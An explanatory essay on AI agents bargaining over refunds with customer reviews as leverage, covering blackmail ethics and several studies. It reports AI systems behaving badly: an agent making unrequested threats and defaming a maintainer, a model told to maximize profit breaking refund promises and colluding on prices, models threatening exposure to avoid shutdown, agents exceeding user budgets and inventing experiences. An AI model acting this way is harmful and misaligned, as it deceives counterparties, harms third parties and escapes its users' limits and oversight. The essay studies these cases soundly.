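Some libertarians see no reason to forbid blackmail. Walter Block and David Gordon, quoted by Econlib, describe it as "the offer of a commercial trade". In their view, the blackmailer offers to stay silent for money and, if the other person refuses, exercises the right to free speech. Block has also compared blackmailers to bakers, who hand over bread only if the customer pays. Berman replies that a baker does nothing wrong by keeping the bread, whereas a blackmailer typically threatens to wrong someone. His reply doesn't apply to the heater's buyer, who threatens only to post an honest review.

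The buyer also has no general duty to write reviews. If 70 people may keep quiet about their broken heaters for nothing, it seems odd to forbid the next person from doing so for $80. The seller would rather pay than have the review appear. The legal scholar Leo Katz asks how taking money can be worse than a disclosure the victim would like even less. He answers that we should judge blackmailers by what they take, not by what they threaten. That explains why taking the extra $500 is like theft, but it counts in favor of a buyer who takes only the $80 that was already theirs.

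Refunds can also be hard to get without leverage, and a review may be the only leverage some buyers have. If they couldn't bargain with it, sellers who ignore polite requests would benefit most.

Economists have also asked whether blackmail could help as private law enforcement by making misconduct more expensive. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, found the effects uncertain even for threats to expose crimes. Paying off a few complainers costs a seller little, so it gives the seller only a weak reason to fix the problem.

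These arguments justify pressuring the seller better than they justify agreeing to stay silent. A buyer can usually apply pressure by announcing an honest review, without promising to hide anything. This may work less well because the seller can't pay to remove the review, but an updated review that mentions the refund is still worth something to the seller.

### Why selling silence can be worse than staying silent

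Criminal law offers a reason to treat selling silence differently from staying silent. US courts have generally not punished people merely for failing to report a crime, but the Model Penal Code makes it an offense, called *compounding*, to accept money for not reporting one. Berman explains the difference by people's motives for keeping quiet. They may be loyal to the criminal, afraid of revenge or distrustful of the police, which can make their silence easier to forgive. Someone who offers to stay quiet for money probably has no such motive.

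Selling a bad heater usually isn't a crime, but people who don't write reviews also have everyday excuses, such as being busy, being unsure whether they used the product correctly, or not wanting to hurt a small business. A buyer who posts a review and then deletes it for money can't use any of these excuses. This helps fill the gap in Lindgren's theory by explaining how selling a warning could be wrong even if nobody has to give one.

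Another reason not to bargain with a truthful review is fairness to other reviewers, whose reviews the buyer probably read before choosing the heater. Reading them doesn't oblige the buyer to write one, just as borrowing from a library doesn't oblige anyone to donate books. But someone who took a company's money to remove a book that criticized it from the library would wrong the other readers, even if they had donated the book.

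How wrong the sale is depends on what the review said. Shoppers can judge from photos whether a heater is ugly, but not whether it will stop working after a week. If it smelled of burning plastic, the missing review could lead to a fire. Many philosophers accept a duty to prevent serious harm when doing so is easy, and posting a warning takes only a few minutes. A buyer who noticed the smell may have a duty to speak. They could still demand the $80, but they shouldn't agree to stay silent in return.

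Many complaints fall somewhere between matters of taste and matters of safety. A heater that stops working is mostly a nuisance, but it could be dangerous for an elderly person on a freezing night. A buyer can't know who will read the review, which is a reason to be cautious about trading it for a refund.

### The comparison with confidential settlements

If selling a review is wrong, confidential settlements may look wrong too. In these settlements, a company pays someone who sued it, and both sides promise not to discuss the case. Lawyers routinely arrange such deals, and few people call them blackmail. Berman sees nothing wrong with making a good-faith threat to sue and then dropping the case for appropriate compensation, because a legal claim is its holder's to give up.

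People usually defend confidentiality on grounds of privacy and compromise. A victim of harassment may not want strangers to know what happened. As Barnes argued, settling also spares both sides a lawsuit, and a company may be more willing to settle if the complaint stays private.

In *Settlements and the Erosion of the Public Realm* (1995), the philosopher David Luban argued that lawsuits benefit the public by creating precedents and bringing facts into the open, and that private settlements can prevent this. Secrecy makes the problem worse. In the 1990s, for example, Firestone confidentially settled lawsuits over failed tires, years before a recall of millions of tires in 2000.

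The privacy defense does little to justify refund-for-removal deals. The heater's buyer usually has nothing embarrassing to hide, and a defect in a product on public sale isn't the seller's private business. The compromise defense is stronger when the facts are in doubt. For example, a buyer who learned they had misread a manufacturing date could reasonably agree to withdraw the accusation as part of a settlement. But if both sides know the heater failed, paying for silence doesn't resolve any doubt about the facts.

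Settlements and refund-for-removal deals are both a safety problem when they hide a dangerous product. A settlement that hides a dangerous tire is no better than a refund that hides a dangerous heater, because the larger payment doesn't protect the next driver.

### Threatening to speak and selling silence

Whether taking money for silence counts as blackmail can depend on who suggests the deal. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) describes Madeline, who may lawfully publish a truthful book about her former clients. She may accept money for her silence if they offer it, but she commits a crime if she asks for it. Berman likewise thinks that accepting an unprompted offer is "hardly virtuous" but not wrong, as long as the recipient didn't hint at a threat. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect the clients from pressure, but it doesn't help people who wanted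 to read Madeline's book.

The same is true of reviews. If the heater's seller offers $80 for a deletion unprompted, shoppers lose the review just as they would if the buyer had demanded the deal, even though nobody has threatened the seller. If the buyer warns that an honest review will appear whatever happens, the seller may feel threatened, but shoppers lose nothing. Even "refund or one star" does shoppers no harm if the seller refuses and the buyer posts the truth. They lose the review only if the seller pays and the buyer keeps quiet, in which case the buyer has used a warning meant for other people to get their own $80 back.

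## How do AI agents behave when they bargain for someone?

No published experiment has measured how often a consumer agent threatens a bad review when its user asks only for a refund. The closest tests put agents in disputes where reviews are already part of the bargain, so they show only what agents do with a review once somebody has mentioned it. The evidence on whether an agent would bring one up by itself is indirect.

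### A refund, two reviews and an apology

In *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), people from more than 75 countries argued by text chat over a basketball jersey. The buyer had ordered it for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one, while the seller believed the order was correct and all sales were final. Each also learned that the other had posted a negative review of them. They could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and an apology. If no partner turned up within seven minutes, GPT-4 took the other role.

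Some of the people threatened to leave bad reviews. In one conversation, the buyer accused the seller of changing the listing after the sale and wrote, "Expect more negative reviews". The seller threatened to warn other sellers and post about the buyer on other sites, then offered to delete one review if the buyer deleted the other. The buyer replied with an insult, and they didn't reach a deal.

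Each player divided 100 points among the outcomes they wanted and earned a bonus of up to $3 for getting them. In an example Hale and colleagues give, the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller only about the buyer's review, so both collect the full bonus by trading one for the other. This refund-for-removal deal gets a perfect score because the scoring leaves out the shoppers who would have read the review. Training a consumer agent on a score like this would teach it to make such deals.

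Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) replaced both people with AI agents in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*. They ran 250 of these disputes for each of four models and compared them with 248 conversations between humans. Each agent had a personality and priorities drawn to match the human players, and could accept an offer or walk away. A text classifier rated how angry each message was. Each model's anger figure below is the human average plus the gap reported for that model.

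| Who bargained | Ended with someone walking away | Average rounds | Average anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13% | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 0.50 |

All four models wrote angrier messages than the humans did. Claude's were the angriest, but it still reached a deal every time. Kwon and colleagues also sorted what each side wrote by strategy. One category, "power", covers threats and accusations, such as "You are a liar, I will write more negative things about you!" Claude's mix of strategies came closest to the human one, and it made threats and accusations about as often as people did.

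Both sample conversations end with the buyer's review deleted. In the GPT-4.1 conversation, the buyer said it would have to keep its review up unless the seller made concessions, then settled for a partial refund and the deletion of both reviews. In the Claude conversation, the buyer dropped its refund demand in return for an apology and the deletion of both reviews. That buyer's top priority was its reputation, so the deal may have suited it, but under the same deal the owner of the broken heater would lose both the $80 and the review. Two conversations can't show how common such endings are, and Kwon and colleagues don't report how often the agents agreed to delete a review.

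The disputes also differ from the heater case in ways that make deletion more likely. The instructions listed the reviews among the issues to resolve, so no agent had to come up with the idea of using one. The seller had also posted a review, which gave the buyer a reputation to protect. Some agents bargained in ways that didn't match the priorities they were given, which is worrying if a user has told an agent that the review matters more than the money. All four models are well out of date, and nobody has published the same test on their successors.

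### Agents that receive threats

*EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle other people's emotions, includes a review threat against a seller represented by an AI agent. A simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after buying something with a 14-day return window and threatens to leave bad reviews. One service model repeated the policy in every reply, and the customer ended up more upset than at the start. A version trained on such conversations acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong and offered a fix that the policy allowed, which the customer accepted.

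This is one case with a simulated customer, who may be easier to calm than a real one. It suggests that a seller's agent can respond to the complaint behind a threat without paying the customer to keep quiet. But the test rewards the model for improving the customer's mood, so offering money for deleting a review might have scored just as well if the policy had allowed it.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied threats more generally. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an agent's user, for example with $100 of negative ads about the user's business, and the agent can give in or refuse. They then tried to give the agent a *surrogate goal*, which is to prevent something harmless to the user as if it were the real harm. If the agent minds the other side burning $100 as much as it minds the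 ads, the other side can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the other side burns the money, the user isn't harmed.

Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model spots the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary kind, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. This matters for review threats because it shows that a company can shape how its agent reacts to pressure, though a paragraph of instructions may not be enough.

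The scheme is a poor fit for truthful reviews, though, because it assumes that the threatened act only does harm. That may be nearly true of a negative ad bought out of spite, but an honest review of the heater also warns other shoppers.

### Haggling over prices

Most research on bargaining agents is about negotiating prices for new deals, and Hale and colleagues caution against applying the results to disputes. Anger tends to win concessions from someone negotiating a new deal, but in a dispute it tends to make both sides escalate. A buyer who dislikes one car dealer can also go to another, while the heater buyer can get the $80 back only from the seller who has it. Price experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether threats work, but better evidence about whether agents respect the limits their users set.

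*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. Each pair of models bargained over 50 products at five budgets, for up to 30 rounds. When a strong model sold to a weak one, the buyer paid 1 to 2 percent more than a strong buyer did. When a strong model bought from a weak one, the seller received about 7 to 14 percent less. On an $80 refund, 2 percent is $1.60, which a user with a weak agent would hardly notice.

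An agent could do a user more harm by breaking the limits the user set. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents to reject any deal over budget, yet GPT-4.1 exceeded its budget in about 2 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in about 12 percent. This happened only when the budget was below the full retail price. Some budgets were even below the seller's cost, so the agent should have given up. A refund dispute is similar when the seller has refused and the user has told the agent, "Don't offer to take my review down." If agents broke that instruction as often as GPT-4.1 broke its budget, about 2 in 100 such disputes would include an offer the user had forbidden.

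Weaker buyers also kept bargaining after the seller had named its lowest price, much as Grok 4.7 kept writing about the train fare it couldn't recover. Others were instructed to hide their budget unless they had to reveal it, but some disclosed it when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. A consumer agent could make the same mistake by telling the heater's seller that its user would settle for $60, or that the user hadn't planned to write a review anyway.

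Buyer agents with larger budgets bargained less hard. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budget levels where agents did best and worst. An agent that knows its user would be content with half the money may stop bargaining once it is offered half.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, lets customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Its developers found that agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, so answering fast gave a business a much larger advantage than offering something better. If the heater's seller opened with "$80 if you delete the review", an agent that took the first acceptable offer would never find out whether the seller would have paid the $80 with the review still up.

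### Does it help to be aggressive?

Some users want their agent to be pushy, like the man who wished for "a little Karen". Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether such instructions help when agents trade real goods for real money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Some asked for friendliness and others for hard bargaining, including one who wrote, "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Claude agents then bargained for them in an office marketplace for a week with no human intervention, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

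The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran the market several times and secretly gave some employees its smaller model, Haiku 4.5, in place of Opus 4.5. Opus got about $2.70 more when it sold an item and paid about $2.50 less when it bought one. The median price was $12. In one run, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65. In another, Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

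The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as the other employees rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred the results they got from Haiku. A user who gets the heater money back might also be satisfied without realizing that the agent promised more than it needed to.

The colleagues in this experiment were trading second-hand goods, with no grievance between them and good reasons to stay polite, so it offers little guidance on how an agent would treat a seller that had ignored three emails. But one agent invented a personal experience. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, it apologized for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person chatting online. An agent playing the same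 role in a heater review could describe a cold night that never happened.

Vaccaro and colleagues studied tone on a larger scale in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). People from around the world wrote prompts for AI agents, which then took part in well over 100,000 negotiations. Another model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it stressed warmth and, separately, dominance. Warmth was crucial to success. Dominance helped agents claim a larger share when they reached an agreement, but had no significant effect on other outcomes.

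A larger share is of little use to the heater's buyer because the seller owes a fixed $80. Reaching any agreement matters more, which favors a courteous agent over a threatening one. But the agents in the competition were strangers who both wanted a deal, whereas the heater's seller already has the money and can stop answering. Neither study tested an explicit threat, so they don't show whether a review threat would have worked better for a buyer whose polite requests have failed.

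### Disputes in a simulated business

In longer simulations, AI agents have made threats that nobody asked for. In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs published *Vending-Bench*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock by email and paying a daily fee. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money without delivering. It sent increasingly extreme legal threats and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay.

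Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to showing an agent invent a threat in a payment dispute. But the model had lost track of what was happening, and today's models are much better at keeping track of long tasks. The experiment is now mainly useful as a reminder that an agent can make a threat because of its own mistake. For example, a consumer agent that misses a refund confirmation could threaten a seller that has already paid.

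Andon Labs reported more deliberate misconduct a year later. In February 2026, it instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize the model's bank balance after a simulated year. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired product, the model promised one but never sent it, reasoning that every dollar counted. It promised suppliers exclusivity in return for better prices while buying from their competitors. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded the rival agents to fix prices.

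Here the model was the seller, so its broken promise is a warning to buyers. If the heater's user deletes the review before the seller's agent pays, the user could end up with neither the money nor the review. The model's skill at collusion is another concern, because two agents that can agree to overcharge customers can presumably also agree to hide a review from them. However, the model had been told to do whatever it took, which encouraged this behavior, and a model may treat customers worse if it suspects that they aren't real. A company would probably give its selling agent narrower instructions, but a user in a hurry might well tell a consumer agent to do whatever it takes.

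### Vague instructions and bad habits

Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied instructions of that kind in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. In their main task, people saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 percent of those who reported the roll themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them and set its goal by choosing a point between accuracy and profit. Fewer than one in five of them chose complete accuracy. People are apparently more willing to set a goal that leads a machine to lie than to lie themselves.

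"Get me the most money you can" is the same sort of instruction. A user who would be ashamed to claim falsely that the heater caught fire might still choose the setting that makes an agent more likely to claim it, and could truthfully say afterwards that they never asked for a lie.

The researchers also had people write plain-language instructions for a human or a language model to carry out. Human agents followed fully dishonest instructions less than half the time, while the models usually obeyed. Warnings against cheating made the models obey less often but usually didn't stop them entirely. The warnings worked best when they named the specific behavior and came with the user's own request. Users who switch from a human assistant to software may therefore lose the safeguard of someone who balks at sending a false threat. The experiments tested lying, so they bear on invented fires and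 inflated losses. They don't show that a model would be just as willing to threaten an honest review, or that doing so would be wrong.

An agent could also learn to threaten from its own successes. Many agents now keep a memory of past tasks, and a note such as "seller paid after I mentioned one star" may shape what they try next. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of learning by giving models memories that mixed sound advice with misleading lessons, then asking for help with related problems over three rounds. One of the 36 failures it covered was an assistant coming to see aggressive public complaints as the way to get results. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticized careful answers.

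Most of the harm from the misleading memories appeared in the first round, when Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave bad advice in 77 percent of cases. By the third round, the share was unchanged if the model received no feedback, but rose to 83 percent if the biased user had been rewarding shortcuts. Letting the model correct its own memory reduced first-round failures to about 20 percent. These figures cover all the risks tested, from medicine to food safety, with no separate result for complaints. The memories were also written to mislead, whereas a real agent's note that a threat worked could be accurate, which might make the lesson harder to unlearn.

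### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. He had closed the agent's code submission because the project required a human who could show that they understood the change. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. In the article, it called Shambaugh prejudiced and insecure, presented invented details as fact, and used personal information it had found online. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later apologized.

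Many people in online discussions at the time doubted that software had done this by itself (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh went through the agent's public activity and reports on The Shamblog that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the article 8 hours into that period. That pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but someone could still have told the agent to retaliate.

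The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the article or reading it in advance. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down", but also the line "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down had appeared.

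Shambaugh, also on The Shamblog, estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Outsiders cannot determine which is true, because the operator is anonymous and has released no full record of the agent's activity. The operator also had an obvious reason to play down their part, and left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

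The case resembles a review threat in that the agent asked for something, was refused, and used public criticism to pressure the person who refused. A user who tells a consumer agent to deal with the seller and stop asking questions gives it much the same freedom as the operator gave this agent.

But MJ Rathbun never said it would publish the article unless Shambaugh accepted the code, and it didn't offer to take the article down in return. It attacked after the refusal, which is closer to retaliation than to a threat. Shambaugh also owed it nothing, while the heater's seller owes $80. A consumer agent that posts an honest review after the seller refuses a refund follows the same sequence, but the article was wrong because it was partly false and attacked a volunteer's character.

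False content can still persuade people. The Decoder reports that about a quarter of commenters on the controversy sided with the agent. Shambaugh could answer the agent because he had technical knowledge and a free day to write his own account. The owner of a one-person shop might have neither if an agent accused the shop of selling a heater that caught fire.

AI models have made conditional threats in testing. Shambaugh points on The Shamblog to 2025 tests by Anthropic in which models tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose extramarital affairs. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The models were also protecting themselves and had few other options, whereas a consumer agent that is refused a refund can still dispute the charge with the user's bank. Still, the tests show that a model can work out for itself how to use damaging information as leverage.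 Threatening a one-star review is much milder than threatening to expose an affair, so an agent may see less reason to hold back.

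## What should an agent do when a review could win a refund?

A consumer agent works for its user, but its deals with sellers can hurt other shoppers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published principles for conflicts of this kind. Consumer Reports and Stanford have worked on the related problem of making an agent loyal to its user.

### What the developers' principles imply

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a description of how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should be "honest and considerate" toward the other side in a negotiation but shouldn't represent that side's interests. In the heater case, Claude could press for the full $80 without worrying about the seller's profit. But it couldn't invent a fire or bluff by announcing a review that its user has no plan to post, because Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with.

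Claude's constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect other people. Under it, Claude should also take care before helping with anything legal but moderately harmful to third parties, which describes many refund-for-removal deals. Claude can still help in some cases, depending on how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. An agent that considers only the one review it would delete will usually find the harm small, even if 23 other agents are making the same deal with the same seller.

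Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked for, so inventing a threat is worse than passing on one the user requested. But needless refusals, lectures and constant requests for confirmation count as failures too. If Claude won't do part of a task, it should tell the user instead of quietly doing a weaker version.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The instruction "Get my money back" leaves many such situations open. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around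 Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the people it affects. Both values would seem to apply to shoppers who lose a warning about a heater.

OpenAI still leaves most decisions to the user. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can help that person reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as the decision itself. An agent asked to write "refund or one star" could likewise warn that the message may backfire, then let the user choose. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI has made controlling side effects a principle that users can explicitly override. If a missing review counts as a side effect, a user could perhaps tell the agent to ignore it. He complains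 that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, and trading an honest review for money the seller owes is a difficult case.

### What loyalty adds

Work on loyal agents starts from a conflict between the user and the company that supplies the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A heater seller could have a similar deal, and the agent might then recommend deleting a review in exchange for $80 when a firmer email would have won the $80 with the review left up. According to *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, companies currently have no obligation to disclose such conflicts.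 The brief proposes a duty of loyalty for the companies behind consumer agents.

Consumer Reports and Stanford are trying to build agents without these conflicts. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes one that serves the user's interests "first and foremost", and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* adds that it should act transparently and securely. In Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, loyalty means putting users above counterparties whose interests may differ. Those counterparties include the heater's seller but not the next shopper. On a narrow reading, loyalty even favors deleting the review, because the user gains $80 and gives up almost nothing.

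Loyalty to the user could also be read more broadly. In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood imagines Bob, who asks his agent to find a good dishwasher so that he doesn't have to wade through online reviews. If other buyers' agents have traded away their reviews, Bob's agent has less information to work with. People who use consumer agents therefore share an interest in keeping reviews that each of them might be willing to sell. Greenwood's later *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) proposes a framework for testing agents' loyalty. A test that covers refund disputes would need to count the loss to other shoppers, or it would reward deletion just as the scoring in the basketball jersey experiment did.

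None of these principles mentions trading customer reviews for refunds. Greenwood's example does mention reviews, but only as something for Bob to avoid reading.

### Three views of the agent's job

On the *instruction view*, an agent should do whatever its user lawfully asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, comes close to this. It required models to honor users' requests unless a higher-ranking instruction, such as a ban on breaking the law, conflicted with them. The review is the user's own words about their own heater, and the user could delete it by hand in seconds. A company that blocks lawful bargains also makes rules for millions of people who never chose it for that role. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) objects more generally to AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few".

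"Lawful" rules out very little here, because US review law puts nearly all its duties on sellers. Short of extortion or defamation, a buyer can do almost anything with a review. An agent with millions of users could hide thousands of warnings this way, while one person who sells a review hides only one. Supporters can reply that the seller who pays may be violating Section 5, and that platforms can enforce their own bans, but these safeguards are weaker because regulators and platforms can't see the deals. The instruction view also defends an agent that obeys a user much better than one that suggests the trade, because when the agent suggests it, there is no instruction to respect.

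On the *separation view*, an agent never links a review to money. It asks for the $80 without mentioning reviews, and the user decides whether to post an honest review. This rule is easy to audit because a search of the agent's sent messages would catch most breaches. It also keeps users well away from conduct that could count as extortion, and makes a small business less likely to mistake the request for a scam.

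Buyers whose agents never bring up reviews when asking for a refund lose less leverage against large sellers than one might expect, because threats of bad reviews worry small shops far more than large retailers. Many people would still worry that a large retailer, with little to fear from one polite customer, could learn to ignore these agents and pay only the humans who complain loudly. But the separation view also lets the agent help its user post an honest review afterwards. If agents did this reliably, a retailer that ignored refund requests would collect bad reviews without being threatened. Agents can also make card disputes and small claims less tedious, which helps someone who paid a domestic seller by credit card far more than someone who sent a bank transfer abroad.

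Under the *open-warning view*, an agent may tell the seller that an honest review is coming while it asks for money the seller owes, but it may not offer to withhold the review for payment. This puts some pressure on the seller, and shoppers still get the review.

An agent can make this distinction clear to the seller by writing that the review will appear whether or not they give a refund. Without that statement, a skeptic could say the distinction makes no difference in practice, because a seller who sees a review mentioned next to a refund request will assume that the money can stop it. Mentioning the review still gives the seller a reason to pay even when a refund can't stop it, since "refunded me in two days" looks better in a review than "ignored three emails".

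The company behind the agent could also check whether the agent's warnings were honest. If users posted reviews after 90 percent of refusals but only 10 percent of refunds, the warnings would have worked as threats, whatever their wording. Some drop is natural, because people lose interest in writing once they have their money back, but a drop that large would suggest that the agent was announcing reviews that users didn't mean to post.

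An open warning still gives the buyer less leverage than a threat. In the earlier example, deleting a review was worth up to $167 to the heater's seller. A review that also reports a quick refund harms the seller somewhat less than one that reports a refusal, but the difference may be worth less than $80. Some sellers would therefore give a refund in exchange for silence but not for a kinder review. Users would lose some refunds as a result, but this loss is smaller than it looks if they have other ways to get a refund. The open-warning view is also the only one of the three that both keeps some of the buyer's leverage and protects the next shopper. Choosing it is a value judgment, and someone who puts more weight on the user's freedom could reasonably prefer the instruction view.

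### Six checks before the agent writes

An agent that adopts the open-warning view can work through these checks in order:

1. *Is the complaint true?* The agent should ask for the order number, a photo and what the user has tried, such as plugging the heater into another socket. It shouldn't add any detail that the user didn't report.
2. *Does the seller owe the money?* The buyer of a heater that died in a week has a good claim to $80. A larger demand needs a reason, such as a repair bill for a burned carpet. If the agent isn't sure of the law, it should tell the user so instead of asserting a right.
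3. *Does the message make silence the price?* The agent should read its draft as the seller would. If the seller could reasonably conclude that paying will stop the review, the draft needs rewording.
4. *Is anyone in danger?* If the user mentions smoke, sparks or a burning smell, the agent should deal with that before anything else. It should tell the user to unplug the heater and should refuse any terms that limit what the user can say about the hazard.
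5. *Has the user approved?* The user should see any message that mentions a review, and any promise about one, before the agent sends it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists sending an email among the actions that can be difficult or impossible to reverse.
6. *Do the platform's rules allow it?* The rules may restrict what the agent can write to the seller, whether it can draft the review and whether it can use the site at all.

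All this could easily become annoying, but the agent can settle much of it by asking one question at the start, "Do you plan to post an honest review whatever the seller does?" If the answer is yes, the agent can truthfully announce the review. If it is no, the agent should leave reviews out of the negotiation. Some users will say they want to post only if the seller refuses. They are free to do that, since nobody has to write a review, but the agent can't honestly tell the seller that a review will appear either way. It should ask for the $80 and let the user decide about the review later.

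### Eight cases

The table gives the verdict of the open-warning view on each case and marks where the other two views differ.

| Case | Verdict | Do the three views agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives honest notice that a review will follow | Send it if the platform allows | No. The separation view leaves the review out |
| The agent writes "Refund the $80 or we post an honest review" | Remove the condition | No. The instruction view sends it where lawful, and the separation view drops the review |
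| The agent demands $580 to hold back an honest review | Refuse | Yes, if nothing supports the extra $500 |
| The user wants to threaten or post a false review | Refuse | Yes |
| The user wants to offer deletion of an honest review for $80 | Refuse to make the offer | No. The instruction view makes it where lawful |
| The seller offers $80 for deletion, unprompted | Tell the user and ask for the refund without the condition | No. The instruction view accepts if the user wants to |
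| The heater smells of burning and the seller offers $80 for silence | Refuse the silence and report the hazard | No. The instruction view could accept where lawful |
| The agent thinks of a review threat by itself | Don't send it | Yes |

An honest notice that a review is coming is acceptable because the complaint is true, the seller owes the money, and the review will appear whatever the seller does. But if a site bans review threats as broadly as Etsy does, its staff may mistake a notice for a threat, so the agent should ask for the money there without mentioning a review and let the user post one separately.

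The conditional threat for $80 is the hardest case to judge. It is probably lawful in much of the United States, but if it works, the next shopper doesn't find out about the heater. Since the agent can fix this by changing one sentence, it has little reason to send the original. If the user insists on the threat, the agent should say plainly that it won't send it, but the user can still do so personally.

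The problem with the $580 demand is the amount. Without damage or a legal basis for more, the extra $500 can only be payment for silence, and demanding it may well be extortion. If the heater burned a carpet, the agent can attach the repair bill and ask for the whole sum, with no condition about the review.

An agent shouldn't use a false review to win a refund, even if the seller owes the user $80. But the agent can't always tell whether a review is false. If a user who first wrote "it stopped working" later says that the heater caught fire, the agent should ask what happened and whether there is a photo before it repeats the claim to anyone. Meanwhile, it should keep asking the seller for the $80, because the heater may be broken even if the user exaggerated about the fire.

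When the user wants to offer to delete a review in return for a refund, the review is already online and shoppers may be relying on it. The offer would also break Amazon's rules, among others. The agent should briefly explain why it won't make the offer and keep seeking the refund. It doesn't need to lecture the user or pretend that they can't delete the review themselves.

Unlike the buyer's offer, the seller's unprompted offer involves no threat against the seller, so the user has done nothing wrong. The user needs to know about the offer, and an agent that hid $80 because it disapproved of the terms would be disloyal.

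If a heater gives off a burning smell, an agent shouldn't help keep that quiet, whatever refund the seller offers. Few supporters of the instruction view would want an agent to help conceal a fire hazard, but if they make an exception for it, they have to explain why a lawful instruction isn't enough in that case. The likely explanation is that other people could get hurt. Other people also lose something, though much less, when a review of a heater that is useless but safe disappears.

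If the agent thinks of the threat by itself, the user hasn't accepted the risks, which include losing an account and, in a bad case, facing an extortion claim. "Do whatever it takes" isn't approval either, because someone who says it about an $80 refund probably isn't thinking about reviews. The open-warning view lets the agent suggest an honest notice to the user, but the separation view wouldn't.

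### Two messages about the heater

Suppose the user has confirmed that they will post an honest review in any case. The agent could send this:

> I'm an AI agent acting for the buyer on order 4471. The heater stopped working after a week, and I've attached a photo. Please refund the $80 by Friday. The buyer will post an honest review either way, and it will mention how you handled this.

It shouldn't send this:

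> I'm an AI agent acting for the buyer on order 4471. The heater stopped working after a week, and I've attached a photo. Refund the $80 by Friday or the buyer will post a one-star review. If you pay, nobody else needs to hear about it.

In both messages, the agent tells the truth, asks for the same $80 and sets the same deadline. The second isn't much ruder, and making it politer wouldn't help. If the seller pays after the first message, the user still posts a review that reports the failure and the refund, whereas paying after the second means no review is posted and the next shopper buys the heater without knowing that it may fail. In the first message, the agent also leaves the star rating open, because a quick refund may change the user's opinion of the seller.

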